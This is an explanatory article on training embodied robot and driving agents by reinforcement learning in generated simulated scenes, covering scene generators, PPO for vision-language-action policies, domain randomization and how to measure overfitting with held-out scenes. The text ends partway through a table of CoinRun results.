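# Reinforcement learning of embodied agents in generated scenes, and how to tell whether they have overfitted

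## Embodied agents, generated scenes and the meaning of overfitting

An embodied agent is a system that senses and acts through a body, real or simulated. Examples include robot arms, self-driving cars, household robots and simulated walking figures. Engineers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. Most of this training happens in simulated scenes, and programs or generative models now produce many of them. Developers also use such scenes to test whether a finished agent is safe.

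An agent that does well in this process may have learned its task, or it may have overfitted by picking up regularities of the scenes, the program that generated them, an opponent that made them difficult, or the underlying simulator. Those regularities may not hold outside the simulator, so the agent can fail there.

### A robot, a banana and a plate

Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, trained a small tabletop arm to pick up one object and put it on another. In one scene, the arm has to put a banana on a plate, with a fork and a glass also on the table. Before each decision, the arm's controller receives an *observation* made up of a camera image, the written instruction and the gripper's current pose. It responds with four *actions*, sent together, each a small change in the gripper's position and angle plus a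 command to open or close. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a large pretrained network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting layout to success or time-out.

The *reward* is the score that the simulator gives after a decision. In this case the arm earns it only by succeeding, and success has an exact definition: the banana touches the plate, does not touch the table and does not touch the robot. Nothing in that rule concerns the glass, so an arm that knocks it over on the way still collects the full reward. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

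$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the length of the episode. If γ is 0.99 and the reward for success is 1, an arm that succeeds at step 20 gets a return of about 0.82, and one that succeeds at step 40 gets about 0.67. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high returns become more likely.

A high return in one scene is worth little, since the arm should also cope with other tables, other plates and other clutter. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore write the objective as an average over a distribution of what they call contexts. A context is whatever fixes the scene, such as a random seed, an ID number or a list of parameters. It stays constant during an episode and can change between episodes. With $c$ for the scene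 and $\pi$ for the policy, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[R(\pi, c)\right]$$

where $R(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of the policy in scene $c$ and $p(c)$ is the probability of meeting that scene. The difficulty lies in $p(c)$. The developer cares about the scenes the agent will meet after training, but the learning algorithm can only collect episodes from the training scenes. A policy can therefore score very well on the average it was able to improve and badly on the one that matters.

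### Why programs now build the scenes

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and the early ones are bad, which is harmless in a simulator but expensive with a real arm or car. Kirk and colleagues note that current algorithms are often not safe or data-efficient enough to learn in the real world without substantial prior training. After each attempt on a real table, someone has to put the objects back, unless they have written a script or trained the robot to do it, and a person or a second model has to judge whether the attempt succeeded. A simulator resets itself, determines success directly from the objects' positions and runs many copies of a scene in parallel.

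Choi and colleagues also argue that training on a physical robot can lead to overfitting. A laboratory can set up only so many real tables, so this training usually covers a handful of scenes, and a model that began with broad abilities becomes a specialist in those few.

Simulation alone does not solve this, because somebody still has to build the simulated tables. When the same researchers trained a policy on three hand-designed scenes from SimplerEnv, an existing simulation benchmark, it succeeded in 96.7% of attempts on those scenes but only 36.0% on 100 generated ones. Their generator took about 47 minutes per scene on a single graphics card, or about two minutes when it could reuse existing objects. On manual inspection, 85% of the generated scenes were fit for training without human correction.

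Generating more scenes also has limits. In *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) point out that randomly generated scenes may be too easy to teach the agent anything. They outline a closed-loop alternative in which the agent's performance guides the generation of the next scene. The system is a proof of concept, and they have not yet trained an agent on its scenes.

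### One generator, two jobs

Developers want many generated scenes for an agent to practice in during training, and a few defective ones do little damage. Before people stand next to a robot arm or a car, developers also use generated scenes in safety tests, as evidence of how often it will fail, including under rare conditions.

*SimFoundry* (2026) describes a system that generates scenes for both training and evaluating policies. It reconstructs a real scene from a video, then produces variations of the scene, its objects and its tasks. Policies trained on the output worked on real robots without further training. Scores in simulation also predicted real ones well, with a mean correlation of 0.911 across seven manipulation tasks and five policy architectures.

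A test loses its independence when its scenes come from the same generator as the training scenes. Suppose the generator never produces a transparent plate. The arm then gets no practice with glass plates, and the test never includes one, so the arm's weakness with them doesn't lower its score. The same score on scenes from an unrelated source would be much better evidence that the arm is safe.

The correlation in *SimFoundry* is a serious answer to this worry, since real robots share none of the generator's blind spots. But it covers only conditions that the researchers set up on real hardware. The worry remains for conditions that nobody has staged, which are mostly what a safety test is about.

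### Four levels of overfitting

A policy has overfitted when its success depends on features of the training setup that will be missing where the policy is supposed to work. The usual measure is the generalization gap, the success rate on the training scenes minus the success rate on held-out scenes. A training setup has several layers, however, and a policy can come to depend on any of them:

- **Particular scenes.** The arm reaches for the spot where the banana lay during training and closes on air when someone has moved it.
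- **The generator's habits.** Every generated plate lies in full view, so the arm handles any new scene of that kind and fails when a cereal box hides half the plate.
- **The adversary that picks the scenes.** A second program, whose aim is to make the arm fail, always puts the glass to the left of the banana. The arm learns to swing in from the right and knocks over a glass that stands there.
- **The simulator's errors.** The simulated gripper can hold a banana by its very tip because the friction is wrong, and the real gripper drops it.

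These examples are invented, but in practice each kind of overfitting needs its own test. New scenes from the same generator can expose only the first kind. Testing for the second requires scenes from another source, and testing for the third requires a new adversary. Testing for the fourth requires real hardware or at least a different simulator.

Results from Choi and colleagues illustrate the difference between the first two levels. Policies trained on a single generated scene succeeded in 94.3% of attempts there and in 53.2% on unseen scenes from the same generator. With 50 training scenes, the two figures were 80.5% and 77.9%, so dependence on particular scenes had almost disappeared. But the 50-scene policies succeeded in only 63.3% of attempts on tables whose objects came from a different generative model. A held-out set from the original generator would not have revealed this drop.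 The drop doesn't cleanly measure overfitting to the original generator's style, though, because 48 of the 100 objects on the new tables were of kinds absent from the training scenes, and unfamiliar objects are harder in any style.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which a robot learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary is fixed and predictable, the robot learns to lean against the wind it expects at each point. When the wind is removed, the robot still leans and may fall over. In the paper's experiments on simulated walking robots, agents trained against a single learned adversary remained easy for new adversaries to exploit. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) describes the same weakness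 in earlier defences for two-player games. In both papers, the adversary pushes or plays against the agent rather than arranging scenes. An adversary that arranges scenes can also become predictable, so the same risk exists, but these results do not show how large it is in that setting.

The reason for the fourth level is that reinforcement learning, as Vinitsky and colleagues observe, does not account for the possibility that its model of the world is inaccurate. If an error in the physics raises the return, training will favour behaviour that uses the error. The same is true of errors in a world model, a learned predictor that can replace a simulator.

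### Why the problem went unnoticed

In most of machine learning, testing a model on its own training data is unacceptable, but in reinforcement learning it was normal practice. Kirk and colleagues write that popular benchmarks, including the Atari video games and the MuJoCo physics tasks, scored a policy on exactly the environment it had trained in. The generalization gap is then zero by construction, whatever the policy has learned. This practice suited the classical problem, which was to learn to act well in one given environment, where "generalizing" meant coping with new situations inside it. It does not suit training in an environment that stands in for another one where the policy is meant to work.

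Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, explained why simulators make memorization easy. A simulator is a finite, deterministic program whose only randomness comes from a seed, the number that starts its random-number generator. With a fixed seed and enough episodes, the agent encounters no new randomness, and memorization becomes, in their word, "inevitable". They therefore split the seeds into training and test sets, as other researchers split data, training on between 1 and 100 seeds and testing on 100 others.

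One of their tasks was Thrower, in which a simulated arm throws a ball at a box whose position depends on the seed. The average return on the test seeds was about −101 after training on one seed, −75 after two and −53 after five (higher is better). It rose only to −50 with 100 training seeds, so five box positions were nearly enough. The researchers then put five boxes in the scene and added a number to the observation to mark the correct one. The policy now overfitted even with 100 seeds, so this modest change to the task had raised the number of training scenes needed from a handful to more than they had tried.

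Zhang and colleagues also checked for memorization directly, by multiplying the reward in some regions of the task by random numbers. With one training seed, the Thrower policy readily learned the meaningless reward. With 100 seeds this was much harder, and the policy followed the real reward instead. But training on many box positions did little to help the policy tolerate noisy observations. When they added noise, the return of the 100-seed policy fell from about −50 to −94, nearly as low as that of a one-seed policy without noise.

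Most of these tasks were small and clean, so "five seeds" is not a guideline for a robot with a camera. In the researchers' own experiment with natural images, an agent had to uncover a hidden picture of a handwritten digit bit by bit and then name the digit. It still showed a gap after training on 10,000 pictures.

LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks for vision-language-action models, still scores models the old way. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that its test tasks had the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals as its training tasks, with shifts in starting position too small to see. Models that scored above 90% on it fell as low as zero when the researchers moved objects or altered the tasks. When told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there, one model made the grasping motion where the bottle usually stood.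 It made almost the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. The models had learned from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, so the result is evidence about the scoring more than about the training method.

Some newer models do far better on altered scenes. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites success rates of 85.7% for the model π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt on LIBERO-Plus, another perturbed version of the benchmark, although some other models still degrade drastically there. VLANeXt's developers tried many designs and kept the one that scored best on LIBERO-Plus, so that benchmark was no longer an independent test of the model.

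## Building the scenes and training a policy across them

Every method of building scenes varies some things and leaves others constant, and an agent can learn to rely on whatever stays constant. To find out what an agent may have overfitted to, a developer therefore has to start with how its scenes were built. Household scenes mostly come from hand-written rules or from a language model that plans the layout. Driving scenes often come from recordings of real traffic.

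### Houses built by rules

*ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) introduced a program that generates furnished houses for simulated household robots. The program made 10,000 houses in one hour on a workstation with four graphics cards. AI2-iTHOR, an earlier collection for the same simulator, has 120 scenes.

The program starts from a room specification, a hand-written tree that lists the rooms, their relative sizes and which of them must connect. There are 16 of these, for houses of one to ten rooms. The program then draws the outline. For a house with $n$ rooms, the length and the width are usually whole numbers of metres, drawn at random from the range

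$$\left[\max\left(2,\; 3\sqrt{n}-1.5\right),\;\; 3\sqrt{n}+1.5\right]$$

A four-room house starts as a rectangle with sides between 4.5 and 7.5 metres. The program cuts smaller rectangles out of the corners, making more cuts in larger houses. It then splits the result into zones, such as a bedroom with its bathroom or a kitchen with its living room, and splits each zone into rooms. Finally, it enlarges the plan by a random factor between 1.6 and 2.2 to give the robot space to move.

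The program then adds doors, followed by wall colours, lighting and furniture. To furnish a room, it divides the free floor into rectangles, chooses the largest one 80% of the time, and picks an object that fits and belongs there. Annotations for 108 object types specify where each belongs. A fridge, for instance, can stand in a corner or against a wall, but never in a bathroom. The program subtracts the occupied area, including a margin for walking, and repeats the procedure, usually seven times per room. It places some objects as a group, such as a dining table with its chairs.

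The program places small objects on the furniture last. It bases the probability of each object appearing on a type of furniture on counts from older, hand-modelled rooms, with a few adjustments. If mugs stood on 30% of the counter tops in those rooms, the starting probability is 0.3. The program adds 0.2 for a counter top, then a random number between −0.3 and 0.1 that is chosen separately for each house, which makes some houses tidier than others. If that number is −0.1, the program tries to put a mug on a given counter with probability 0.4.

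A validator then checks that a robot can move through the house. It searches outward from one position over a grid with 25-centimetre spacing and rejects the house unless every room has at least five reachable grid points. After a rejection, the program tries again with the same room specification, so that houses with difficult layouts do not become rarer in the collection.

The 16 specifications can produce over 100 billion layouts by the researchers' count, but all the layouts draw on the same 1,633 objects. Each house has a single floor and right-angled walls, and a fridge always has its back to the wall. The views through the windows come from 22 photographic backdrops taken in Seattle and San Francisco.

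Some of these regularities are harmless. Deitke and colleagues deliberately put toilets only in bathrooms, because an agent that had to search every room for one would have a much harder task and learn more slowly. Real homes have the same regularity, so an agent that relies on it has learned something true about them. The risk comes from regularities that real homes lack, because nothing in the generated scenes lets the agent tell the two kinds apart.

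Two details of the procedure also affect how new the test scenes are to the agent. Deitke and colleagues reserved some objects for validation and test houses, but only among types with more than five models, so models of rarer types can appear in both training and test houses. The counts used to place small objects come partly from AI2-iTHOR, one of the benchmarks on which they tested their agents. Good results there from agents that never trained in its rooms are therefore slightly less independent than they look.

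### Scenes planned by a language model

Hand-written rules cover only what their programmers thought of. *Holodeck* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 for much of that work instead. GPT-4 takes a description of a room or home and proposes a floor plan, a list of objects and relations between them, such as a lamp next to a sofa. Software then retrieves matching objects from a large library of existing 3D models and searches for positions that satisfy the relations. The layout no longer depends on fixed specifications, but scenes can still contain only objects from the library.

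EmbodiedGen, a system from the Chinese company Horizon Robotics and its partners, also generates the objects. *EmbodiedGen* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit for making objects with realistic sizes and physical properties, along with backgrounds, for several common simulators. *EmbodiedGen V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that turns a written task into a complete scene.

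To make an object, the system generates a picture from a text description, then a 3D shape from the picture. The raw shape usually has holes and redundant faces, so the software repairs it. It then approximates the shape with simple convex pieces so that a physics engine can simulate contact reliably. A vision-language model estimates the object's real size, mass and friction from rendered views.

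To make a scene, a language model sorts everything the task needs into five roles: the room, the main piece of furniture, the objects to handle, some distracting objects and the robot. In a second query, the model arranges them in a *scene graph*, here a tree in which each object's parent is whatever holds it. For "Place the fruit onto the plate on the table", the room is the root, the table and the robot are its children, and the fruit, the plate and the distracting objects are children of the table.

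The software then places the objects, parents before children and large ones before small ones. A position $\mathbf{p}_c$ for object $c$ on its parent $p$ has to satisfy

$$\mathbf{p}_c \in \mathcal{H}_p, \qquad \text{Support}\big(\mathcal{B}_c(\mathbf{p}_c), \mathcal{H}_p\big) = 1, \qquad \text{IoU}\Big(\mathcal{B}_c(\mathbf{p}_c), \bigcup_{j} \mathcal{B}_j\Big) = 0$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_p$ is the usable surface of the parent, $\mathcal{B}_c$ is the object's footprint, and the $\mathcal{B}_j$ are the footprints of objects already there. The object must lie on the surface, the surface must hold it up, and its footprint must not overlap any other. Objects the robot must handle also have to be in front of it and within its reach. Finally, the simulator lets everything settle under gravity, which removes small gaps and overlaps.

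This method's scenes and tasks vary far more than ProcTHOR's, since the objects, the backgrounds and the tasks can all be new. However, the target is always within reach, the objects in these tabletop scenes are rigid, and every shape comes from the same few generative models. The language model also proposes a narrow range of tabletop objects. Among the 100 scenes generated by Choi and colleagues, the task in two is to put a ceramic teapot on a tray beside a mug and a plate, and in another two it is to put a cucumber in a metal colander beside a knife and a cutting board. The 3D models differ within each pair, but the content is the same, and a random split can easily put one scene from a pair in the training set and the other in the held-out set.

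### Traffic rebuilt from recordings

For self-driving cars, developers can take scenarios from recordings of real traffic. The company Waymo publishes a large set of these, each about nine seconds long, with a map of the lanes and the position of every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian recorded ten times a second. MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator, can load a recording, rebuild the road and put the learning agent in place of one of the cars.

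With recorded traffic, developers don't have to invent plausible road users, and the scenes vary as real streets do. But in a plain replay, the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does. If the agent brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may run into it, and that crash is little evidence of how well the agent drives. The agent could also learn that others never yield to it. Developers can replace the recorded drivers with simple rule-based ones that keep their distance, but those rules are another regularity the agent can learn.

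Recordings of ordinary traffic contain very few crashes or near-crashes, which is one reason researchers use adversarial methods to alter the other cars' paths. Another approach trains the policy in a video model instead of a hand-built simulator. The model predicts what the camera would see next, but its predictions have errors too.

### From an instruction to 100 scenes

Choi and colleagues, who trained a robot arm to put one object on another, used the language-model route throughout. They gave GPT-4o an instruction such as "put the pen in the pen holder", and it produced a scene graph with the roles and relations described above. EmbodiedGen then built the scene for ManiSkill 3, a simulator that runs many copies of a scene in parallel on graphics cards.

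The 100 scenes contain 516 different objects. Each scene takes 47 minutes to build, most of it spent on things other than the objects to be moved. The background alone takes about 25 minutes, and each object takes about four. The researchers shrank any object too large for the arm's gripper, which opens to at most 74 millimetres. This was sensible, because the policy learns nothing from a target the arm cannot hold, but it also means that the policy was never given a target too wide to grasp.

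GPT-4o checks each object at three points. It compares the intermediate picture with the description, looks for defects in the 3D shape, and then compares the finished object with the description, because the shape can differ from the picture. On a single attempt, 83.3% of objects passed the first check, 75.2% the second and 91.9% the third. When an object fails, the system tries again with a new random seed. It needed an average of 1.37 attempts per accepted object.

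### What the automatic checks miss

Choi and colleagues judged that 15% of scenes needed correction by hand, even though these scenes had passed all these checks. Wang and colleagues report a similar result for EmbodiedGen V2, where 83.3% of task scenes were usable without changes. The remaining faults were mostly objects with the wrong relative sizes, poor starting positions and unstable objects.

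These faults are in how objects fit together, but the three checks cover only one object at a time. A mug the size of a bucket can look normal when pictured alone. An experiment by Wang and colleagues on 200 generated objects also suggests that the checks are mainly visual. When they switched off the quality checker, human annotators accepted 91.0% of the objects, down from 96.5%. The share of attempts in which a scripted robot arm could pick up the object hardly changed, from 98.6% to 98.1%.

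That pick-up test also can't show whether the simulated object's mass and friction match the real object's. A model guesses both values from pictures, and the arm lifts the object in a simulation that uses those same guesses. A pass shows only that the object is easy to lift in the simulator, so an object with the wrong friction value could still pass.

Sometimes the checker is also part of the system it checks. EmbodiedGen V2 labels the parts of an object, such as a handle, so that a robot can grasp it in the right place. A vision-language model merges parts that belong together, and the test for a correct division also depends partly on whether a vision-language model accepts it. Adding the merging step raised the pass rate from 56.5% to 69.5%, but some of that gain may come from the model accepting its own merges. Only half of the 200 objects passed every stage of the labelling, including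 the search for a stable grasp.

A scene can be physically valid and still not be what was requested. Yeo and colleagues had a language model rearrange ProcTHOR houses, for example to narrow a passage. If the proposed position of a chair would put it inside a bed, their software moves the chair towards that position in small steps and stops before the collision. This always prevents overlaps, but the chair may stop before it reaches the place where it would narrow the passage. Even without a collision, the model may wrongly predict how a shift of two units will change the room. The researchers therefore show the model a new image after each change and ask whether the change had the intended effect. This catches some mistakes, but it relies on the same model's weak spatial reasoning.

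Some missed faults do more harm than others. If the target is out of reach, every attempt fails, which mostly wastes episodes. A scene in which the banana starts on the plate would be worse, because it satisfies the success rule at once and rewards the arm for doing nothing. None of the three object checks would find this fault, but running a policy that stands still in every scene would.

### Training on a single reward

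Researchers call a reward that comes only with success *sparse*. A network that started from random weights would almost never place a banana on a plate by accident, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Choi and colleagues therefore began with a version of π0, a VLA with about three billion parameters, that had already learned from BridgeV2, a data set of robot demonstrations, mostly of picking and placing. It succeeded in 9.7% of attempts across the 100 scenes, which is low but gives reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce.

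The training algorithm is a variant of proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues published in 2017 in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO collects a batch of episodes with the current policy and then adjusts the network in several steps on that batch. The danger is that it adjusts too far. The batch only shows how the old policy fared, and it says little about a policy that behaves very differently. PPO therefore tracks how much more or less likely each action has become:

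$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation, $a_t$ the action taken, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the policy that collected the batch and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with its adjusted weights θ. The algorithm then maximizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

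$\hat{A}_t$ is the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than what the policy would usually achieve from that point. The clip function holds $\rho_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and Choi and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Within a batch, making an action with a positive advantage more likely therefore raises the objective only until $\rho_t$ reaches 1.2. If the advantage is negative, making the action less likely helps only until $\rho_t$ falls to 0.8. The minimum in the formula removes the clipping when a bad action has become more likely or a good one less likely. The objective then keeps its full slope however far $\rho_t$ has moved, so the algorithm can still reverse these changes.

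The advantage is also what lets a single reward at the end teach the arm about its earlier moves. A small additional network, the value head, estimates the return that the policy can expect from the current situation. After each decision the algorithm computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$$

where $V$ is that estimate, and it combines the present and later values of $\delta$ into the advantage. Suppose the estimate is 0.3 while the gripper hovers over the banana and 0.7 once it has a firm hold. With γ at 0.99 and no reward yet, $\delta_t$ is about 0.39. The grasp gets credit although the banana is nowhere near the plate.

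Large models need a further change. Each decision of the arm consists of 28 numbers, seven for each of its four actions. If an update makes each number just 3% more likely, the whole decision becomes about 2.3 times as likely, well above the limit of 1.2. Choi and colleagues raise $\rho_t$ to the power 0.2, which reduces 2.3 to about 1.18. They report that without this step, most of the gradients were clipped away and training collapsed immediately.

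They also had to keep training the vision-language part of the model. When they froze it and trained only the part that outputs actions, success often rose at first, then levelled off and eventually fell towards zero.

### Adding noise to a flow-matching policy

PPO needs the probability of each action, and π0 does not provide one. It is a *flow-matching* model: it starts from random numbers and shifts them in ten small steps until they form a sequence of actions. Once the starting numbers are given, the outcome is fixed, so there is no usable probability to put into $\rho_t$. An earlier method called ReinFlow solves this by adding a little random noise, of a size that the network learns, to every step:

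$$\mathbf{A}^{\tau+\Delta\tau} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mathbf{A}^{\tau} + v_\theta\,\Delta\tau,\;\; \sigma_\phi\right)$$

$\mathbf{A}^\tau$ is the half-finished actions, $v_\theta$ is the direction in which the model shifts them, and $\sigma_\phi$ is the amount of noise. Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to compute, and the log probabilities add up over the steps.

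Choi and colleagues went further and cut the ten steps to one, and saw no drop in success. Success after training was 79.8% with one step, 77.2% with two and 77.3% with four. With only one run per setting, these differences mean little, but they make a large drop unlikely. Some drop would be expected, because the single normal distribution that one step produces cannot represent two equally good but different movements, such as reaching around a glass on the left or on the right. The one-step policy also needed 0.073 seconds per decision instead of 0.172.

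### Dividing a fixed budget

With a fixed computing budget, training on more scenes leaves fewer episodes for each one. If 100,000 episodes are split evenly, each scene gets 2,000 when there are 50 scenes and 1,000 when there are 100. With a sparse reward, the useful part is smaller still. At the starting success rate of 9.7%, 1,000 episodes contain about 97 successes, and in a scene where the policy starts at 1%, they contain about ten.

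Choi and colleagues kept the batch size the same for every number of scenes, so this trade-off applied to their policies. As the number of scenes grew, success on the training scenes fell steadily, while success on new scenes rose and then levelled off at about 25 to 50 scenes. They suspect that part of this levelling off comes from each scene getting a smaller share of the batch. If so, the figure of 50 scenes depends on their training budget and should not serve as a rule for others. To test this, they would have had to increase the budget along with the number of scenes. Training took five days on eight graphics cards, so giving each of 50 scenes as many episodes as a single-scene policy gets would take 250 days on the same machines.

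An equal share is also more useful in some scenes than in others. If the policy always or never solves a scene, the outcomes hardly differ and it can learn little from them. In *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) selected training episodes for navigating robots on this basis. They discarded invalid configurations, then ran the current policy five times in each remaining candidate and kept only those with two or three successes.

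### Domain randomization

Within each scene, developers usually vary settings such as lighting and camera position at random from one episode to the next. The idea of this *domain randomization* is that a policy cannot depend on a value that keeps changing. If the range is wide enough to include the real value, the real world is just one more variation. The training objective then averages over these settings, written ξ here, as well as over the scenes $c$:

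$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[R(\pi, c, \xi)\right]$$

It is much cheaper than making new scenes, because it needs no new objects. Choi and colleagues used the following ranges:

| Setting | Random range |
|---|---|
| Object position on the table | an area of 20 by 30 cm |
| Object rotation | full circle |
| Height of the robot | raised by 0 to 5 cm |
| Joint angles of the robot | up to 0.1 radians (about 6°) either way |
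| Camera position | up to 5 cm either way along each axis |
| Brightness of the directional light | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Colour of the ambient light | 0 to 0.6 for each of red, green and blue |

When the camera moves, the software rotates it to keep it pointed at the same spot on the tabletop. The parameter table has no entry for mass or friction. The researchers relied on well-matched controllers instead, and found little need to measure the real robot's physics as long as the simulated and real arms both reached most of the commanded positions closely. This may be enough for picking up light objects, but it would be a riskier assumption for a task in which an object has to slide.

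On the real arm, the policy trained on all 100 scenes succeeded in 75% of attempts, against 21.7% for the model before reinforcement learning. Each policy made ten attempts in each of 12 scenes. Most of the improvement came from better handling. Handling failures, such as missed grasps and dropped objects, fell from 66.7% of attempts to 18.3%, while mistakes about which object to move fell from 18.3% to 6.7%. The researchers credit the realistic scenes, the randomization and the controllers together. They did not repeat the real-arm test with any one of the three removed, so it is unclear how much the randomization contributed.

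Choosing the ranges is a problem of its own. If a range is too narrow, the real value may lie outside it. If it is too wide, the task can become so hard that the policy learns slowly or settles for clumsy, cautious movements. OpenAI automated the choice in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), a project in which a human-like robot hand turned the faces of the cube. Training began in a single simulated environment without any randomization. From time to time the algorithm set one parameter, such as the size of the cube or the friction of the fingers, to the edge of its current range and measured how well the policy coped. If it did well there, the range grew, and if it did badly, the range shrank. The policy also had a memory, so it could adjust to the particular physics it encountered during an attempt. The real hand completed the solution in 60% of attempts when the cube needed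 15 turns and in 20% when it needed 26, the hardest case. (A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn.)

### When training without the noise works better

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) found cases where an agent does better after practising under conditions different from those it will face, contrary to the assumption behind domain randomization. The name refers to a tennis player who learns the strokes in a quiet hall and then plays outdoors in the wind.

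They built small versions of the video games PacMan, Pong and Breakout, in which they could list every possible state. For each state and action, a game has a fixed probability $p_{ij}$ of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. They added random noise to these probabilities:

$$T_\delta(s_i, a, s_j) = \frac{|S|\,p_{ij} + \delta_{ij}}{|S| + \sum_j \delta_{ij}}$$

$|S|$ is the number of states, and each $\delta_{ij}$ is a random number with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5. In the noisy game, a ghost in PacMan can occasionally jump to a place that no legal move would reach. The researchers tested agents in the noisy game, comparing those trained in it with those trained without noise. They did this for 60 variants of the games, with 500 agents per comparison and 1,000 training games for each agent.

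In many variants, the agent trained without the noise scored higher. The same happened with a more meaningful change. In a PacMan game where ghosts could teleport, agents trained with ordinary, randomly moving ghosts beat agents trained with teleporting ones.

Which agent did better depended on what the two had tried during training. When both had explored nearly the same combinations of situation and action, the agent trained in the quiet game usually did as well or better. When the noise led its agent into situations the other never saw, the agent trained with noise did better. The statistical support for this is moderate. Bono and colleagues report correlations of 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong between the difference in exploration and the gap in score. As they define that gap, their explanation requires a negative correlation, but the printed values are positive, so there is probably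 a sign error. The difference between their group averages is in the expected direction.

The advantage of training in a quiet game must come from how agents learn within a limited number of games, when random events make it harder to tell which actions were good. With unlimited practice in the noisy game, an agent could find the best policy for that game, and training in the quiet game could not produce a better one. OpenAI's method, which starts without randomization and adds it as the policy improves, is consistent with this explanation.

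The main experiments also used agents that store a separate value for every situation and action in a table. These agents have no camera and no network like a VLA's, and Bono and colleagues say that deep reinforcement learning remains an open question. For a robot arm, the useful part is probably their condition about exploration. A camera that sits five centimetres to the left produces images that an arm trained with a fixed camera has never seen, so leaving out that variation is likely to hurt. Small random errors in the arm's movements mostly lead to positions that it would pass through anyway, so a simulator with fewer of these errors may do no harm.

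## Measuring overfitting with scenes the agent has not seen

The generalization gap between training and held-out scenes is easy to compute, but its meaning depends on how researchers split the scenes, how long they trained the agent and where the held-out scenes came from.

### The procedure

The scenes have to be split into training and test sets before any training, and each scene's objects have to go in the same set as the scene. Careful researchers also keep a third set, the validation scenes, for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, because scenes used for those choices no longer give an independent score. Deitke and colleagues generated 10,000 houses for training household robots, another 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for the final test.

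A random split can separate near-copies, such as the two teapot scenes of Choi and colleagues, leaving one in the training half and the other in the held-out half. Their 100 tabletop scenes contain four such pairs, each with the same task and the same distracting objects. A random split into equal halves separates a given pair with probability 50/99, so about two of the 50 held-out scenes will have a near-copy in the training half. Even if the arm did 20 points better in those two, the held-out average would rise by only 0.8 points. With a more repetitive generator the error would be larger, and it would be safer to group the scenes by task and assign each group as a whole to training or testing.

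The researchers then train several agents on different numbers of scenes. Choi and colleagues randomly split their collection in half three times, each time using one half for training and holding out the other. They put the training scenes in a fixed order and trained one policy on the first scene, another on the first three, and so on up to all 50, so each larger training set contained the smaller ones.

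To compare these agents, researchers also have to hold something constant. Most fix the number of training steps, so each scene gets fewer attempts as the number of scenes grows. Others train every agent until it reaches the same success rate on its own training scenes, so the amount of training differs. Both methods are defensible, but they measure different things, so a reader has to know which one produced a result.

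Finally, each success rate needs an interval. Suppose the agent makes $k$ attempts in each of $m$ held-out scenes. The standard error of its average success rate is then roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}}$$

Here $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the true success rate across scenes, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance of a single attempt within a scene. More attempts per scene reduce only the second term. With 50 scenes, 100 attempts per scene, a $\sigma_b$ of 20 percentage points and a $\sigma_w^2$ of 0.15, the standard error is about 2.9 points. Treating the 5,000 attempts as independent would give about 0.6 points, which greatly understates the uncertainty about performance on new scenes. Comparisons between two agents on the same scenes are more precise, because a hard scene usually lowers both scores.

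### How many levels it took in CoinRun and Procgen

The best-known measurements of this kind come from video games, where new levels are easy to generate. In the platform game CoinRun, a character starts on the far left and has to reach a coin on the far right without touching an obstacle. A program builds each level from a random seed. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on an unlimited supply, each for 256 million time steps. They repeated the experiment with five seeds and with two image-processing networks, one with three layers and one deeper.

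| Training levels | Simple network: training | Simple network: new levels | Deeper network: training | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

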